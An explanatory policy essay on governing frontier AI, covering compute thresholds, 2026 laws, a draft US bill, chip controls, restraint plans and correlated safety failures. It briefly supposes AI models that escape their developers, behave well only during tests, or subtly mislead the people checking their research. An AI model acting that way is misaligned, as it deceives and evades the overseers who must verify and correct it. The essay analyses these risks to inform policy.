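One way to get more out of a finished model is to run it for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Repeated attempts can also help. If a model succeeds at a hacking task 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once will probably see it fail. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40%, and with 60 it is 95%. Repetition helps most when the attacker can quickly tell which attempt worked. A hacker usually knows immediately, whereas checking a biological design may take weeks in a laboratory.

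Tools can also add to what a finished model can do. Google DeepMind combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger to make Big Sleep, the first agent of this kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Once someone publishes a good set of tools, others can copy it easily. Governments can add things the developer never had, such as classified data or secret knowledge of software flaws. Testers outside government may not be able to estimate how dangerous those combinations are.

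Rules tied to training compute can miss all of these gains. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers once might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or tries many times. Only the larger model would exceed the European threshold of 10^25. The extra computation costs money on every task, so it may be too expensive for a popular chatbot but worthwhile for an attacker with one valuable target.

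The trained model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and many other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, and the same tools would achieve less with a weak model. Training thresholds therefore remain useful for deciding which models to examine first. Nine of the 11 people who wrote *Position* work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if regulators paid less attention to models. But *Position* recommends adding to the existing rules, not replacing them.

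Regulators could require developers to repeat their tests when better tools appear. They could also place duties on a business that turns an ordinary model into a much stronger hacking system, since the original developer may not know about it. Company-wide rules, such as internal reporting and incident reviews, would cover unreleased models. None of these measures would control a person running an open-weight model at home, which is why Goemans and colleagues also recommend investing in resilience.

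### Which laws apply in December 2026?

The main laws on frontier models mostly require companies to test and disclose. Only the European Union has a clear power to remove a model from the market:

| Place | Status | Main duties | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Above 10^25 training operations: test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the weights | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
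| California: SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations: publish safety information and report critical incidents, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | No |
| New York: RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | No |
| United States: federal | No general law on frontier models | None specific to releasing a frontier model | No power designed for this purpose |

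The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if the model's abilities justify it. This allows the EU to regulate small but dangerous models, though officials have to identify them first.

California's law has weaker penalties, capped at $1 million per violation, but it partly covers internal use. The largest developers must regularly send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. Ansari's point that training thresholds don't account for how people run a model still applies, because a developer whose training runs stay below 10^26 operations doesn't have these duties.

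### What could Congress let the government block?

In September, US Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed the FRONTIER Act.

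Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A judge in Washington would have to order the halt, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

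Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule would prevent an obvious bribe, but a company could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

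*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it may make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. One possible reason is that courts could treat a narrow new power as a limit on broader existing ones. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible policies that Congress should adopt. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, the company called the wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and said it would revise it.

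A high bar has some justification, because a government that could block any model it disliked might punish a company for its politics. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this concern is plausible. Requiring officials to bring evidence before a judge makes such abuse harder. Because the draft covers use as well as release, it might also let officials stop a company from running a dangerous model internally.

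The word "imminent" is a more serious problem than the damage figures. The danger from an open-weight model may develop over months, as people remove its safeguards and build better tools. By the time it is imminent, thousands of people may already have copies, and a court order against the developer would achieve little. The reported wording is also unclear about whether 100 separate attacks costing $20 million each would meet the $1 billion test.

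A company can publish a model's weights in minutes, while evaluators and courts need time to assess the model or hear a case. Congress could partly fix this by requiring a completed evaluation and a short waiting period before any company publishes the weights of a frontier model. Officials could act later on models that stay on the company's own servers, because the company can still switch them off.

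## One bottleneck or several

No group that works on AI safety has enough money, staff and political support to pursue every intervention intensively. A campaigner who asks Congress for a waiting period on open-weight models has less time for other measures, such as chip controls, whistleblower protection or DNA screening. Each group therefore has to decide whether to put nearly all its resources into one intervention or divide them among several.

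### When does concentrating beat spreading?

Concentrating effort on one goal is better than splitting it between two when half the effort would bring less than half the result. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and wants two laws, which it values equally. If the full sum would give either law a 40% chance of passing and half the sum would give it only a 10% chance, the foundation should choose one law, because it can then expect 0.4 laws, compared with 0.2 if it splits the money. But if half the sum would give each law a 30% chance, splitting is better, because the foundation can expect 0.6 laws.

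This rule assumes that each law is worth the same with or without the other, which is often false in AI policy. A limit on training runs does little unless somebody knows where the chips are, so chip tracking and training limits are worth more together than apart. Backups overlap, so each adds less while the other is working. A second login check, for example, adds little if email filters already stop nearly all phishing, but it matters a great deal if the filters fail. The choice also depends on what other groups are doing, since a cause with ten well-funded campaigns gains less from an eleventh.

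### The case for concentrating on chips

Some measures achieve little unless they are strict or broad enough. According to Barnett, only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow the discovery of better methods. A government that imposed a moderately strict cap could therefore face most of the political opposition that a very tight one would provoke, for a small part of the benefit. Similarly, if a chip registry covers only half the world's chips, anyone who wants to hide a training run can use the other half.

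Political attention is scarce too. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, and a legislator may be willing to fight for only one AI bill. If a coalition asks for ten things, its opponents can grant the one they mind least and declare the matter settled. Carlsmith calls widespread political will the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint. But this is a better argument for concentrating on public understanding than on chips, because political will helps with nearly every intervention.

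Chips stand out among the bottlenecks because control over them makes other rules enforceable. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Peter Barnett points out that governments would need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI development as to halt it. Officials who can see what large clusters are doing can enforce a ban, a limit on the pace of development, or a requirement to use certain safety techniques. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that chip monitoring also helps inspectors find forbidden research, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas at a scale that is harder to hide. But courts and officials can enforce liability law and whistleblower protections without monitoring chips.

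### Is a single chokepoint too brittle?

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against relying on one restriction. They say a country that depends mainly on keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands could lose its protection if someone finds a cheaper training method. The damage would be worse if the country had neglected its other defences. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but governments could partly enforce it because a bomb requires enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, since the core techniques are well known and rivals can match frontier models within months. Ansari also describes better methods as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

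Kapoor and Narayanan worry that a failing restriction will lead to harsher ones. If chip controls didn't stop dangerous abilities from spreading, governments might restrict open-weight models, then ordinary customers' access to private models, and then what researchers may publish. People who favour such measures should say in advance where they would stop. Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every restriction, however. They consider export controls modest, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

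Their alternative is resilience, which they admit is politically difficult. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and hospitals, schools and power companies have to improve their own defences. A president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order, but spreading the effort takes more cooperation, which the US government already struggles to organise.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that officials keep choosing compute rules, despite their fragility, because the rules suit the existing enforcement system. Export-control agencies write thresholds, license shipments and audit infrastructure, and they can apply these methods to chips but not to a user's intentions. But the easiest thing to regulate may not be the most dangerous. Ukraine's military uses AI models with only millions of parameters, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful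 than an Nvidia H200. Another small system, a Chinese one, is trained on a set of pictures to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

Gupta and Reddie also think compute rules are easy to reverse. Officials never defined exactly which misuse they wanted to prevent, so their successors could drop a rule without showing that the danger had passed. When the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy. In December 2025, the Trump administration approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie would test whether systems can carry out dangerous tasks, such as designing a new toxic molecule or writing a working exploit, and adjust the compute thresholds based on the results.

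They don't claim that compute is irrelevant, and their military examples don't show that it is. A small targeting model can sink a ship, but it can't take over AI research or escape from its developer. A model that might do those things currently takes an enormous amount of compute to train.

### Would one cheaper method undo chip controls?

More efficient training methods help leading developers as well as followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", which gives each developer a stronger model for the same investment. If training needs a tenth of the compute it did before, a capability that took 10^26 operations now takes 10^25, so more developers can afford it. A company that can afford 10^26 operations now gets a model that would previously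 have taken 10^27. The largest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and a government that monitors them has some warning before the capability spreads.

That reply is a good defense of monitoring but a weak defense of a worldwide cap. Under a cap, the largest developers stop, and a more efficient method helps the others catch up sooner.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that better methods help mostly at large scale. If that is right, limits on compute may also slow the algorithmic improvements that could undermine those limits. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were building ever larger models. If governments stopped that growth, the same researchers could look for methods that suit small clusters. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right,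 because frontier compute kept growing throughout it.

Chip controls are therefore a poor permanent defence, but they can still be worth having temporarily. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could use compute controls to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building a world-ending system. Carlsmith expects those first years to be the most valuable for safety research.

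### Even the chip-centred plan has several parts

*The Closing Window* examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett's plan for doing so builds on MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union imposes extra duties. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.

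To enforce such a limit, governments would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, check what the chips were doing and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research into more capable AI and into training across scattered computers. Each country would let others verify these measures. People could keep using existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous.

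Barnett expects that restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to enforce or check them. Some have worked elsewhere. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Others are untested in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no country has used this right. The author, Aaron Scher, guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative.

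The plan fails if any of these parts fails. Suppose chip tracking and chip monitoring each have a 90% chance of working and research limits have a 30% chance, all independently. The plan then has a 24% chance of working (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3). Perfect chip tracking would raise this to 27%, but improving the research limits by the same ten points would raise it to 32%. These numbers are invented, but a plan like this gains most from strengthening its weakest part, which here is probably the research limits rather than the chip measures.

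 A government that adopted this plan should therefore put its next dollar into checking research.

Concentrating chips also gives power to whoever holds them. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent from large cloud companies, which inspectors can monitor more easily. But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which deals with military uses of AI, warns that a state can come to depend on a provider that also serves as a chokepoint. The state may be unable to verify the provider's records, and the provider may refuse a disputed order.

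### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Methods keep improving; new approaches or longer running make training limits ineffective; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases models that can survive without human help |
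| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chips; training across scattered computers improves; research limits fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics becomes less favourable |
| Possible | Cheats defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violations |

Most of these paths meet at the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. According to Barnett, eight of the other 14 could directly cause it. Once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor everyone who might run it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Ordering the developer to delete it wouldn't be enough, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

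A failure that looks reversible can have irreversible consequences. Suppose several states refuse inspections. Research limits then fail, methods improve, and somebody trains a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to notice. The states could accept inspections the next year, but they couldn't remove the model or the methods from the world. So the four reversible problems deserve early attention, even though they sound the least serious. Three of them are political, and there is some precedent for solving the hardest. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust.

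Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. That reasoning could justify almost any restriction at any time, but Barnett avoids the problem by recommending relatively cheap preparations, such as tracking chips, developing monitoring technology, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities and talking to China. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and they show which failures could cause others but not how likely that is.

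People who disagree about whether to halt AI development can still agree on keeping the option to halt it. MIRI wants a global halt, and its *Announcing* (2026) quotes a June statement from Anthropic that it would be good for the world to be able "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

### Three weak barriers or one strong one?

Defences against misuse or accidents can back one another up, so the arithmetic differs from that of Barnett's plan. Three independent barriers that each stop only 60% of failures let through 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), while a single barrier that stops 90% lets through 10%.

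If a shared cause defeats all three barriers a tenth of the time, they let everything through on those occasions and 6.4% on the rest. Overall they let through 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.064, or 15.8%, which is more than the single barrier does. A shared cause that defeats them only about 3.8% of the time is enough to cancel the advantage of having three.

| Defence | Failures that get through |
|---|---|
| One barrier that stops 90% | 10% |
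| Three independent barriers that each stop 60% | 6.4% |
| The same three with a shared cause of failure | 15.8% |
| Those three and a fourth that stops 60% but shares the weakness | 12.3% |
| Those three and a fourth that stops only 40% but doesn't share it | 9.5% |

Adding more barriers with the same weakness could never bring the figure below 10%. Adding a barrier that fails for different reasons helps more, even if it is less reliable.

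Cost matters as well. If one barrier that stops 90% of failures costs as much as three independent ones, each of the three has to stop about 54% to match it. Three that each stop only 50% would let 12.5% of failures through, compared with 10% for the single barrier, which would then be the better buy.

The same problem arises inside AI companies. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) against seven conditions in which they might fail. The cheap techniques that fit today's training methods, such as learning from human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. Some techniques with different weaknesses would make models less capable or much more expensive to train, so a company racing its competitors has little reason to use them. The analysis, which Dung and Mai call exploratory,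 suggests that a company with five safety techniques may have much less protection than it would if their weaknesses differed.

### Which levers fail together?

Many of the levers on AI development also have weaknesses in common:

| Shared cause | Levers it would weaken together | Levers that would mostly still work |
|---|---|---|
| Training becomes far cheaper | Training thresholds, export controls, limits on data centres | DNA screening, software updates, disease surveillance |
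| Someone steals or publishes the weights | Access limits, monitoring of customers, recalls | DNA screening, software updates, limits on later training runs |
| Models behave well only during tests | Release licences, safety clauses in contracts, rules that depend on test results | Fixed caps on compute, protection of weights |
| A new US government wants faster AI | Export controls, federal licences, purchasing rules | State laws, European law |
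| A rival country refuses inspectors | Chip counts, data-centre visits, research audits | Satellite images, foreign intelligence, defences at home |

The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, combined two different ways to intervene: chip licences and controls on model weights. Both depended on one administration, and the next administration abandoned them at the same time.

A funder who already supports export controls would gain little protection by adding a campaign for training thresholds, because a cheaper way to train models would weaken both. DNA screening is a better complement because it works no matter how much the attacker's model cost to train. But it does nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer, so even a well-chosen backup covers only some of the dangers. To guard against escape, whistleblowers might be a better complement to chip monitoring, since an employee can report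 a secret project whose chips the inspectors never found.

### One organisation and the whole field

A small organisation usually has to specialise, even if the whole field shouldn't. In a fundraising appeal, for example, MIRI (2025) projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute every three hours in the second quarter of that year. It planned $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research, including most of its work on governance, and $2.6 million for operations. About seven people worked on communications. An organisation of that size can't also run DNA screening campaigns, test models and lobby state legislatures.

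MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about 2022, though its leaders had concluded by the end of 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. After ChatGPT appeared and public interest in AI risk grew, MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. It preferred an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. If that proved politically impossible, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

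One person there disagreed, arguing in a note in the update that research was still what MIRI could do best compared with other groups. The writer thought that solid technical arguments for regulators, scientific advisers and company managers were scarcer than philosophical arguments for the public. A reader accepted that campaigning for a halt might be right for MIRI but asked whether it was the best use of everyone else's next dollar.

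MIRI has left room for other groups to do different work. It still supports a little alignment research of its own, helped set up a shared office for safety organisations, and often suggested that engineers who didn't fit its own research apply to Redwood Research. This division of labour lets each group build expertise and contacts that it would lose if it changed focus every year.

Specialisation can go wrong if every group chooses the same thing. Twenty groups might each reasonably decide that restraint looks most promising, leaving nobody to work on anything else. A large funder is better placed to notice this than any of the twenty, but groups that share a funder may all have to cut staff if it loses money or changes its mind.

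### Should the field give up technical safety work?

Some advocates of restraint want the whole field to concentrate on it. MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspend frontier research. According to the strategy update, MIRI's leading figures, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, go further and think humans shouldn't attempt alignment until they have made themselves smarter.

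They argue that researchers understand little about alignment. If solving it is far beyond today's methods, a few more years of the same work won't be enough, and most existing research avoids the hardest parts of the problem. The people doing that research could instead be explaining the danger to politicians. Modest technical progress might even make matters worse if it persuaded governments that companies had the problem under control.

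Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks abandoning technical work for it would be a mistake. Governments may fail to agree on a pause, or the pause may end after a few years because nobody can reliably stop secret research into better methods. In either case, people will need to know as much as possible about making AI safe. Human enhancement would probably take too long, since Carlsmith expects that developing it, producing the enhanced people and waiting for them to do the research would take more than a decade. Copying human brains into computers might eventually be quicker, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

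AI systems might do alignment research much faster than people, so Carlsmith prioritizes making such systems trustworthy. Soares and Yudkowsky could object that this relies on AI to solve the problem that makes AI dangerous. If the systems doing the research are subtly misaligned, their results could mislead the people who check them.

Carlsmith concedes that concentrating on a ban makes sense for someone who is highly confident that humanity cannot survive without one lasting decades. The disagreement therefore depends on how hard alignment is and how long a pause could last. The evidence favours Carlsmith on the length of a pause, since better methods make any limit on compute harder to maintain each year. The difficulty of alignment is much less certain. Both sides also have a stake in the debate, as Carlsmith works for a company that is betting on technical safety and MIRI raises money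 to campaign for a halt.

Carlsmith's position is safer for the field as a whole because technical work is useful in more possible futures, though this doesn't make MIRI's own choice wrong. One reader of MIRI's strategy update feared that MIRI would fail to gain political influence while discouraging people from doing technical research. MIRI can avoid the second danger more easily, by presenting its focus as its own speciality and not as advice for every researcher.

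A pause would also create technical work. To decide when it is safe to build the next model, regulators would need reliable ways to tell a safe model from one that only appears safe. Verifying safety is especially hard between rival countries, which fear that inspectors would leak their methods. Technical researchers could make restraint more practical by finding a way to verify a model's safety without revealing how it was built.
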